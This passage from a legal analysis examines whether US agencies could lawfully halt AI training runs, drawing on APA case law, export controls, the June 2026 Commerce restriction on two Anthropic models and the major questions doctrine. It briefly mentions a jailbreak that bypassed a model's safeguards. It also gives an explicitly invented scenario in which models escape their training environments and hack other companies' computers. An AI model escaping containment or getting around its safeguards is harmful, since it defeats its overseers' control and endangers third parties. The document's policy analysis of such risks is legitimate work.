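*Sorenson v. FCC* concerned a more plausible emergency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees a fund that pays for captioned telephone calls for people with hearing loss. One provider, Sorenson, gave away the phones, and the fund's payments rose far above projections. In January 2013 the FCC issued interim rules without taking comments, citing the risk that misuse would exhaust the fund. The D.C. Circuit (2014) agreed that the rate of spending was a cause for concern but did not see a crisis, and it threw out the interim rules because the FCC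 had not supported its claim of an emergency.

This precedent is worrying for an AI agency. The FCC could at least point to money that was leaving the fund faster than expected. An agency whose only evidence is that model capabilities are rising would also need to show that harm is likely before it could finish taking comments.

### Would developers rush to beat the rule?

An agency might argue that announcing a proposed halt would lead developers to start their largest training runs before the rule took effect. Courts accepted that kind of argument during the 1970s oil crisis, when advance notice of a price freeze could have led sellers to raise prices immediately.

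The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that advance notice would cause a harmful rush in *Tennessee Gas Pipeline v. FERC* (1992). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had tightened its permitting requirements without taking comments, predicting that developers would otherwise hurry through environmentally damaging projects. The court reasoned that companies can change prices quickly but plan construction well in advance. FERC had no evidence that developers would or could speed up, and the court refused to accept the agency's expertise in place of evidence. Another appeals court twice rejected a similar prediction about a rush to the border before new asylum rules, because advance notice of almost any restriction may encourage some people to act early.

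Starting a training run takes longer than changing a price but less time than building a pipeline. A developer can't build a new data center during a 60-day comment period, but one that already has the chips could move a planned run up by a few weeks or skip some safety tests before starting. An agency might be able to prove this risk with developers' schedules, cloud contracts or internal messages. A general statement that AI companies are racing each other would be much weaker evidence, although most people in the industry would probably agree with it.

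### Delay and the standard of review

An agency can also weaken its claim of an emergency by waiting. Courts have rejected claims of good cause after agencies delayed for six to eight months, and in one case for two years. But in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court accepted the two months officials spent preparing the rule. An AI agency that had known about a danger since spring and acted in December would need to explain what had changed.

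Judges have disagreed about how much weight to give an agency's view that it had good cause to skip notice and comment. Some decide the whole question afresh, some ask only whether the agency was reasonable, and others decide the law afresh but defer to reasonable findings of fact. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 edition of *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* illustrates the split with a rule that applied sex offender registration retroactively. The Attorney General issued the rule without taking public comments, and federal courts divided over whether this was legal.

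Commentators disagree even about *Sorenson*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2014) read it as giving the agency's finding no deference, while the Congressional Research Service groups it with the cases that still defer on facts. Deference on facts is likely to prevail after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes independently but kept deferential review of factual findings. For a halt rule, a judge would then decide what "impracticable" means but give some weight to the agency's account of what a model did. The choice of standard may not matter much, since courts on all sides read the exception narrowly.

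### What happens when the claim fails

If an agency wrongly skipped comments, courts usually vacate the rule, which ends its legal effect. They seldom treat the mistake as harmless, because nobody can know what the missing comments would have changed. Occasionally a court leaves the rule in place while the agency fixes the problem. If the agency broke only the 30-day requirement, the developer may gain very little, since two appeals courts have postponed such rules for 30 days instead of vacating them.

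After a court vacates a rule, the agency can still adopt a similar one through the proper procedure. Three months after *Mack Trucks*, the EPA issued a replacement that had gone through notice and comment and set higher penalties, as the D.C. Circuit (2013) later recounted. It could act that quickly because it had proposed the replacement in January, the same day it published the interim rule. The ordinary process therefore took about seven months, which would be far too long to stop a run with 40 days left. That might help a future agency explain why it couldn't wait for comments.

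### The military and foreign affairs exemption

Section 553 doesn't apply to a rule to the extent that the rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". An agency that uses this exception doesn't have to show good cause or wait 30 days for the rule to take effect, so officials have a reason to describe a halt as a national security measure.

Courts look at the activity the agency is regulating, not at the label. Donohue contrasts two military cases. In one, a court exempted a rule creating a security zone beside a Navy firing range. In the other, a court refused to exempt rules on contract guards at a facility that produced and tested nuclear devices, partly because the government's reasoning would also have covered the window washers. A rule on commercial AI training would probably not be exempt either, though one limited to models built for the armed forces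 might be.

Courts use two tests for the foreign affairs exception to notice and comment. Some ask whether the rule clearly and directly involves a foreign affairs function, and others ask whether public rulemaking would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences". An appeals court found such consequences in a challenge to a requirement that certain foreign men register after September 11. It reasoned that notice and comment could have exposed intelligence, damaged relations with the men's countries and slowed the defense against another attack.

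An AI agency could make similar arguments if it had classified evidence about a foreign government's plans to steal or use a model. It would have a stronger case if the rule implemented an agreement with China or another country to limit training, because courts generally exempt rules that carry out international agreements. Ongoing talks are not enough. In 2022 the Court of International Trade refused to exempt tariffs on Chinese goods on that basis, and a federal appeals court affirmed its judgment in 2025. In 2020 another court refused to exempt State and Commerce Department rules about 3D-printed firearms, mainly because the government had no evidence that public comments would cause trouble abroad.

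The State Department tried to settle the question with a notice in March 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* quotes its declaration that all federal efforts to control transfers of "goods, services, data, technology, and other items" across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Trade lawyers told the publication that judges would decide for themselves, and one doubted that a judge would care about the Secretary of State's opinion. In June 2026, Donohue also thought courts might not follow the notice, because their rulings have been moving in the opposite direction.

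Even if courts accepted the notice in full, it would cover sending model weights abroad but not training a model in the United States. It also matters little for rules under the main export control statute, which Congress has already excluded from these APA requirements. It could matter more for rules under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A former official told Export Compliance Daily that this act had no such exemption.

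### A statutory alternative from workplace safety

Congress can write an emergency procedure into an agency's statute so that the agency doesn't have to argue good cause, as it did for workplace safety in 1970. Under 29 U.S.C. 655(c), the Secretary of Labor must issue an emergency temporary standard if workers face "grave danger" from harmful substances or agents, or from "new hazards", and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect on publication, regardless of the APA's rulemaking procedures. It also serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which the Secretary must issue within six months.

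The Labor Department couldn't easily use this power to halt AI training, because the danger has to threaten employees at work, and most of the harms people fear from advanced models would fall on everyone. But Congress could give an AI agency a similar power. The agency wouldn't have to prove that taking comments was impracticable, though it would have to prove grave danger, which may be harder.

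The Labor Department's emergency workplace standards have a poor record in court. The department had issued nine before the pandemic. Opponents challenged six, and courts fully upheld only one of those. In January 2022, in *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court blocked another, a vaccine-or-test requirement for large employers, because it doubted that the department had the power to impose it.

### A draft finding for a halt on training

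An agency defending a halt rule would need a finding something like this one, in which all the facts are invented:

> The agency finds that prior notice and comment would be impracticable and contrary to the public interest. In the past 19 days, three models trained above the threshold have left their training environments and broken into other companies' computers. Logs from the developers and the victims confirm each incident. The agency knows of no such incident below the threshold. Developers say four more of their runs will cross the threshold within 45 days. Collecting and considering comments would take about 90 days. Developers may save their work before stopping. The rule expires after 120 days, and the agency will accept comments for the first 30. For the same reasons, the rule takes effect on publication.

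This finding has a good chance of surviving judicial review. Like the FAA after the helicopter crashes, the agency relies on several recent incidents of the same kind. The agency also explains why harm could occur before a comment period ended, which the FCC failed to do in *Sorenson*. It acted within three weeks and doesn't rely on a prediction that developers would rush. The expiry date wouldn't be enough by itself, but courts have sometimes counted a rule's short duration in the agency's favor alongside other reasons.

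The threshold is the weakest part. Developers would ask why the agency had to stop everyone instead of only the three companies involved. The agency could answer that incidents at three different companies suggest a problem with large models in general. But if all three had used the same faulty security software, a limit on computation would seem to address the wrong problem. A threshold based on capabilities would raise further questions, since a developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained it. Public comments could help with these problems, so a judge might wonder whether the agency could have taken a week or two to collect them.

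With only a handful of companies near the threshold, the agency could email them a draft and ask for answers within days. This wouldn't replace notice and comment. In *Mack Trucks*, the EPA had gathered information from the competitors beforehand, but the court found this inadequate because the agency hadn't shown them a draft or told them the proposed penalties. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit also ruled against the TSA for sending a new airport security requirement to airport operators but not to the wider public, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Behind Closed Doors No More*. Still, a quick consultation could catch an obvious mistake in the threshold and would help show that the agency had taken as many comments as the emergency allowed.

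The finding would be much weaker without the three incidents. If the agency instead wrote that models above the threshold "may soon" be able to attack power grids, and cited its own experts, *Tennessee Gas* and *Sorenson* both suggest that a court would probably reject the finding. The agency might do better with test results showing that a recent model could already carry out most of such an attack, and a schedule showing that more capable models would finish training within weeks. If those results were classified, it could ask the judge to read them privately, as the court in *Jifry* did with the intelligence on the two pilots. It is hard to predict whether that would be enough, because none of these cases involved a danger that had yet to cause harm.

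## What happened when the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction 18 days later, after negotiations with the company and before any court had decided whether the order was lawful. The order is the closest US example so far of a halt order on a leading model, although it stopped people from using finished models and had no provision on training.

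### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive security work.

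Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about this, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence "until further notice" before the company exported either model to any destination or to any foreign person, wherever located. This covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges if the company didn't comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over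 AI Models*.

IBTimes UK reported that a single unnamed source familiar with Anthropic had told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. In its posts, Anthropic described the order as taking effect immediately but gave no deadline.

Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide by midnight, which cut off American customers too, although the order was about foreigners. R Street, a think tank that criticized the order, pointed out that people sign up for such services with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, so even accurate location data wouldn't have identified everyone it covered.

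### What each side said about the danger

Lutnick did not describe the security concern in detail. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account on social media that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of bypassing the model's safeguards. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused". Rozenshtein quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

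Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening as the shutdown, described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that every other model it tested could do this too.

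Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government has published no technical evidence contradicting them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers from that center tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

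The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic was warned. Fortune's source said that nobody had told the company of a national security threat before the letter, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that Amodei refused a request. Both could be true if officials had raised the jailbreak as a flaw to fix without calling it a security threat. In a due process case, a developer that had already heard the concern and rejected it would have a weaker complaint about the lack of a hearing. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick when officials first raised the problem and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix it, in a letter published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

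### How the restriction ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On June 26 Lutnick issued a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The letter did not loosen the restriction on Fable 5, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

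The government lifted the controls on both models on the evening of June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026).

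Negotiation took 18 days, much faster than a final judgment but slower than a successful request for a temporary restraining order. It also gave the government concessions that a court could not have ordered Anthropic to make just because the company lost the case.

Other developers noticed the restrictions. On the day of the second letter, another AI company said it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. The order's proviso against mandatory licensing didn't prevent Commerce from restricting the models, because the proviso limits only what the order itself authorizes, and Commerce was relying on a statute.

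### The "is informed" letter and its legal basis

BIS normally controls exports by listing items and destinations in the Export Administration Regulations. Commerce has also fairly regularly used "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters are private and often come before broader public restrictions. Kessler said they don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

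Lutnick cited two provisions, and each has a gap.

The first is 15 CFR 744.22, which covers exports that might help foreign military intelligence. BIS can use it to notify an individual company that it needs a licence. The regulation names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with countries in two of BIS's restricted groups, but Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through a company in Canada. That is a reasonable point about enforcement, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sold online.

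The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act. It requires the Secretary of Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies, and it expressly mentions interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". As codified, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires an interagency process with a notice and comment period. The four House members asked whether Commerce had gone through that process before it restricted the models and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Commerce could argue that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for public comments. That argument makes practical sense, but the wording of the statute is against it.

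### Is using a model an export?

Most of the people Lutnick's letter cut off never received a copy of either model. They typed prompts and read the answers. To treat this as an export by Anthropic, the government needs each step of the following argument:

1. The model is "technology" that the export regulations cover.
2. Letting a person use the model "releases" that technology to them.
3. If the person is abroad, the release is an export. If the person is in the United States but is a foreign national, the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency.
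4. The company needs a licence for an export to that country, which Lutnick's letter supplied by covering every country.

The third step is settled law for ordinary technology. An American company that shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California has made a deemed export to China. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

The first step is less secure. Technology here means information, such as a machine's blueprint, that is needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also notes that the letter doesn't identify the item that the models are needed to make or use.

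The second step is the weakest. According to the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access isn't enough. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that led the software industry to conclude that using a program remotely isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, but the bill was still pending at the end of June. Congress would have little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

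The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, giving people access to the model starts to look like a slow way of handing over the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A determined engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. The analogy is good but imperfect, since copying a model's abilities through its answers may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

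Another possibility, Rozenshtein suggested, is that the model's answers are the technology, because instructions for a cyberattack could be information needed to develop or use hacking tools that the regulations already cover. Anthropic clearly releases an answer to the user who asked for it. But the Harvard essay points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and didn't specify any dangerous outputs. A ban on all use would also cover harmless requests, such as help with a wedding speech. Rozenshtein thought the government could justify a ban that broad only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters weren't good enough.

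Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible and the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain", but both argue that export controls fit model weights much better than access. Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use of a model is an export, and he had to guess at the letter's legal basis because he published on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The government would have had a reasonable case for stopping Anthropic from sending Fable's weights abroad, but a fairly weak one for stopping a Canadian from using the app.

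### What the exclusion from the APA takes away

Congress has closed the usual legal route into court, even for a developer with a strong argument. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, functions exercised under the main part of the Export Control Reform Act are not subject to sections 551, 553 through 559, or 701 through 706 of the APA, apart from two exceptions for penalty proceedings. This exemption removes most of what a developer's lawyers would normally rely on.

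Because section 553 doesn't apply, Commerce doesn't need to provide notice and comment or show good cause for skipping them. Courts therefore don't have to decide whether a danger was urgent enough to justify skipping them, the question that decided *Mack Trucks* and *Sorenson*. It also doesn't help a developer to prove that a letter to one company was really a general rule.

The exclusion of sections 701 through 706 removes the APA's right to sue and its standards of review. A developer can't use the APA to argue that Commerce acted arbitrarily, even if it has good evidence that officials singled out one company's model while leaving equally capable ones on the market. That argument would probably have been Anthropic's most natural complaint. The exclusion also covers section 705, which lets a court postpone an agency's action during review.

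The previous export statute contained the same exclusion, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. That statute made licensing decisions final and unreviewable. Congress was thinking of shipments to foreign buyers, and probably not of a product that millions of Americans use every day.

A developer would still have some arguments. Section 4821 doesn't mention constitutional claims, such as due process or free speech. It also doesn't repeal the comment period in section 4817, because that requirement comes from the export statute and not from the APA. And it covers only functions exercised "under" the export statute, so a developer could argue that if using a model isn't an export, Commerce wasn't exercising such a function. A judge might worry that this reasoning would let anyone avoid the exclusion by claiming Commerce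 had made a legal mistake. The more usual course is an ultra vires claim, which a later section covers.

Judges may also be reluctant to second-guess BIS about security. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, examined BIS's blacklist of foreign companies and concluded that courts would probably keep upholding the agency's broad national security judgments, even though judges now interpret statutes for themselves. That deference would help Commerce defend its view of how dangerous Fable was. It should help less with the meaning of "release", which is an ordinary question of legal interpretation.

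### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software for lawyers was built on Anthropic's models, sued the government on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026), so the order would have affected Legion even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

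Legion claimed the directive exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It asked the court to vacate the directive and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that loses access to the best model for a few weeks can't catch up later.

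Section 4821 was an obvious obstacle to the APA claim. Legion had a more interesting argument about "informational materials", such as books and films, which the 1977 emergency powers act protects from presidential controls. The Harvard essay treats this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. But section 4817(b)(4) bars Commerce from using its emerging-technology power on any technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which contains this protection. Since Lutnick cited section 4817, Legion could have argued that the limit applied directly to his letter. No court got to decide in this case whether a chatbot's answers count as informational materials.

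Anthropic restored access to the models eight days after Legion filed its suit. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm of Legion's own lawyers.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have sued over the directive. It wasn't a party to Legion's case, and when reporters asked about that case, it said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Anthropic was willing to litigate, and was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts over its designation as a supply-chain risk, but here it had reasons to negotiate. It needed Commerce's approval to get its models back, section 4821 had taken away its easiest claims, and a lawsuit might have hardened the government's position as the two sides neared a deal.

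### Could such a letter stop a training run?

A letter like Lutnick's probably couldn't stop a company from training a model in an American data center if only citizens and permanent residents worked on it, because the company wouldn't be exporting anything.

Few leading developers have a staff like that. Suppose the letter arriving at 5 p.m. on day 60 of the 100-day run required a licence before any foreign person could access the partly trained weights. This would be the government's strongest argument, because an engineer who can open the weights has the technology itself. The Harvard essay also says such access is probably a release. The deemed-export rule covers source code too, so a letter could try to restrict the training software.

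The developer would have to cut off those employees that evening. This is easier than checking the nationality of millions of customers, since an employer has immigration records for its staff and can switch off individual accounts. The run could continue if enough of the remaining engineers knew how to operate it. If most of the people who repair failed jobs or diagnose strange behavior were on work visas, the company might have to pause the run until it had rearranged its teams. Rozenshtein warned that controls on weights could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government. Anthropic's foreign employees waited two weeks for the exemption that let them use Mythos 5 again.

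A developer training across data centers in several countries would have a bigger problem, because sending weights overseas is an export in the ordinary sense. It might have to move the whole run back to the United States, if it had enough chips there.

The government would also have to explain why half-trained weights posed a risk of military-intelligence use. It could point to theft by an insider, but it would need a reason to suspect the people it was excluding, or at least to think the company's security was poor. The legal objections raised against the June letter over section 4817's comment period would also apply.

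Officials might not need to order a halt to a training run directly. A developer whose main product was offline would be under great pressure to accept Commerce's terms for restoring it, and those terms could include pausing training of its next model. Nothing suggests that Commerce asked Anthropic to do this in June.

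## Does a halt order need clear authorization from Congress?

A federal order capping training across the whole AI industry would very probably need clear authorization from Congress, which no current statute appears to give. The answer is less clear for an order stopping one training run, because the government could call it a routine use of an existing power against one company. Three of the nine Supreme Court justices also don't think clear authorization is necessary under foreign affairs statutes, the ones an agency would most likely use.

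Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress when it claims power of vast economic or political significance. This argument suits a developer that needs a quick ruling, because it depends mostly on a statute's words and history. Lawyers can write it over a weekend without expert evidence about what the model can do.

### The two steps

A court first decides whether the power the government claims is extraordinary. If it is, the court looks for a clear grant of that power from Congress. If it isn't, the court reads the statute in the ordinary way, and the developer can still win by showing that the statute doesn't cover the order.

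Judges have disagreed about what makes a power extraordinary. Max Sarinsky of New York University counted the justices' positions for a law blog, in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*. He found at least five, and probably six, who would require three things:

- The power is unheralded, meaning that the government hasn't claimed it under that statute before.
- It would transform the role Congress gave the agency.
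- It has great economic and political significance.

In 2022 Justice Gorsuch argued for a looser test, under which political significance alone, or billions of dollars in private costs, could be enough. Some lower courts have followed him. A developer would prefer this test because almost any halt of a leading model would be politically significant, but the developer should still prepare to prove all three.

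At the second step, Congress doesn't have to use any particular words. Even Gorsuch, who takes the strictest view, wrote that "tax on imported goods" would authorize tariffs as well as the word "tariff" would. On that reasoning, a law letting an agency suspend the development of an AI model would be clear enough without the phrase "training run", but a law letting it "regulate technology" would not be.

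### Four old statutes and four new uses

The Supreme Court developed the modern doctrine largely in four cases between August 2021 and June 2023. In each, the government had relied on general words in an older statute for a new purpose.

| Case | Statute | New use | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | A 1944 law on rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | A pandemic ban on evictions across most of the country | The law's own examples were measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and no earlier rule under it came close in size. Nearly $50 billion was at stake. |
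| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | A 1970 law meant to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" | Vaccination or weekly testing for 84 million workers | COVID-19 was a danger of everyday life, not specifically of work, and the agency had never adopted a rule like it. |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | A 1970 law on limits reflecting the "best system of emission reduction" | Limits that would shift electricity generation away from coal nationwide | The EPA had previously based limits on making individual plants run more cleanly, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program. |
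| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | A 2003 law letting the Education Secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency | Cancelling about $430 billion in student debt | Earlier changes under the law had been modest, and the Court thought this one created a new program instead of modifying an old one. |

Chief Justice Roberts later acknowledged that the dictionary definitions of the words in such statutes could have covered what the government wanted to do. The justices rejected the government's readings because of the context, including the agency's past practice and the Constitution's assignment of lawmaking to Congress.

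The dissenters in these cases argued that Congress uses broad words because it can't foresee every problem. That argument has some force for AI. Nobody writing a statute in 1950 could have mentioned training runs, so any use of an old law against one will look unprecedented. But when Commerce restricts exports of a chip invented last year, it is applying an old power to a new technology. The major questions doctrine is a much bigger obstacle to an order forbidding an American company to run a computation in Texas, because Commerce would be claiming a power it has never used on anything.

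### The vaccine-or-test rule

*NFIB v. OSHA* is the closest of the four to a halt order, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its rule as an emergency measure, under the Labor Department's power to adopt temporary standards without first taking public comment. OSHA published the rule on November 5, 2021. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it required employers with 100 or more employees either to mandate vaccination or to let workers wear masks and take weekly tests instead.

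Opponents filed challenges in every regional court of appeals. The Fifth Circuit stayed the rule on November 6, a day after publication, and confirmed the stay on November 12. Federal law sends such challenges to one court chosen by random draw, in this case the Sixth Circuit. Its judges split 8–8 over whether the full court should hear the case first, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, so the case went to a three-judge panel. The panel lifted the stay on December 17 by a vote of two to one.

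OSHA then gave employers until January 10 to adopt a policy and until February 9 to begin testing, according to JD Supra (2022). The Supreme Court heard argument on January 7 and stayed the rule again on January 13, three days after the first deadline. OSHA withdrew it later that month.

The Fifth Circuit's stay lasted 41 days before another court reversed it. A developer that won a stay of that length on day 60 of a 100-day training run would have had just enough time to finish.

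In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), six Supreme Court justices reasoned in an unsigned opinion that Congress had told OSHA to make workplaces safer, not to adopt broad public health measures. They said OSHA couldn't treat COVID-19 as an occupational hazard just because most adults have jobs, since people also catch it at home, at school and at sports events. The three dissenters answered that Congress had written the emergency power for new dangers, and that COVID-19 was an exceptionally large one.

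An agency with an express emergency power can therefore still lose if the danger isn't the kind Congress assigned to the agency. But the majority left room for narrower rules, such as rules to protect researchers who work with the virus. An AI agency's halt order would be more likely to survive a challenge if it were based on something particular to one laboratory rather than on a risk that all advanced models share.

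### The tariff case

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court's most recent major questions case, is also the closest to national security. On February 20, 2026, six justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) doesn't authorize tariffs. President Trump had used the act's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner.

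The justices divided three against three against three on the doctrine:

- Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century of existence, the claimed power had no limit on amount or duration, and by the government's own account trillions of dollars were at stake.
- Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful, but considered the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation led to the same answer.
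- Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. They thought IEEPA was clear enough to satisfy the doctrine, and that the doctrine doesn't apply to foreign affairs statutes anyway.

The case therefore has no majority opinion on whether the doctrine applies to emergency economic powers. The part that binds lower courts is an ordinary reading of the statute, which all six justices joined. They noted that IEEPA lists nine verbs, none of them about taxes, and that the government couldn't find any other law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

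Gorsuch and Barrett both applied the doctrine but disagreed about why it exists. Gorsuch thinks it protects Congress from the executive branch, so he wants specific language before he will find a major power in a statute. Barrett sees it as common sense about how to interpret instructions. In her example from the student debt case, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and asks the babysitter to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter then takes them to an amusement park for two days, the babysitter has probably misunderstood, even though the words covered the trip. Barrett would accept less obvious evidence of permission, such as the parent having approved similar trips before. Sarinsky thinks at least five justices, and perhaps eight, are closer to her view.

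Roberts also refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. He pointed out that dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this passage, but a majority had rejected the same argument in the student debt case, so an agency can't avoid the doctrine by showing that its emergency is real.

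The nine justices' votes on a halt order are hard to predict. Kagan and Sotomayor sided with the government in all four earlier cases, and the three dissenters in the tariff case favor a broad reading of foreign affairs laws. A halt order under a broadly worded security statute could conceivably win without a vote from any of the three justices who applied the doctrine. But the government would have to convince Kagan's group that the statute's words cover training, and that group's votes against the tariffs show that it won't accept every broad reading. Sarinsky concludes in his Notice & Comment post that the facts of future cases may matter more than the justices' philosophies.

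### Does the doctrine apply to national security?

Kavanaugh first set out his exception in June 2025, in a concurrence in the Supreme Court case *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The case was about a telecommunications subsidy fund, not security, but *The New Republic* observed that the concurrence would help the government defend its tariffs.

Kavanaugh addresses the two justifications the Court has given for the doctrine. The first is that it stops Congress from handing too much lawmaking to the executive branch. He replies that the Court has always tolerated much broader grants of power in foreign affairs, so the doctrine has little to protect there. The second is that it reflects what Congress probably meant. He thinks Congress usually means to give presidents flexibility over national security, because they have to respond to threats that change quickly.

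In his tariff dissent, Kavanaugh added examples. In 2004 the Court let the government detain an American citizen who had joined the Taliban, under a law that authorized military force without mentioning detention. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) it let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the hostage settlement, though it acknowledged that IEEPA didn't specifically authorize this. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, thought Kavanaugh had the stronger argument.

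Gorsuch answered that both examples involved powers that the Constitution gives the president directly, such as commanding the military. He accepted that the doctrine may be weaker in those cases, but said that a president who relies entirely on power from Congress must show that Congress granted it, even in foreign affairs. An essay in Lawfare defends the same distinction between the source of a power and its subject. Gorsuch also worried that Kavanaugh's exception would cover almost anything, since climate change and pandemics cross borders too. Roberts rejected the exception only for tariffs, which belong to Congress alone, and did not decide whether it applies to other foreign affairs powers. Kavanaugh replied that judges have no settled way of deciding which powers a president holds independently.

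If the order halted a training run, Gorsuch's approach would favor the developer. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, and a president has no obvious power of his own to tell a private company what to compute. The government could point to his role as commander in chief if it believed a foreign state was about to steal the model. That role might justify measures to prevent the theft, but it is a weaker justification for stopping the training run.

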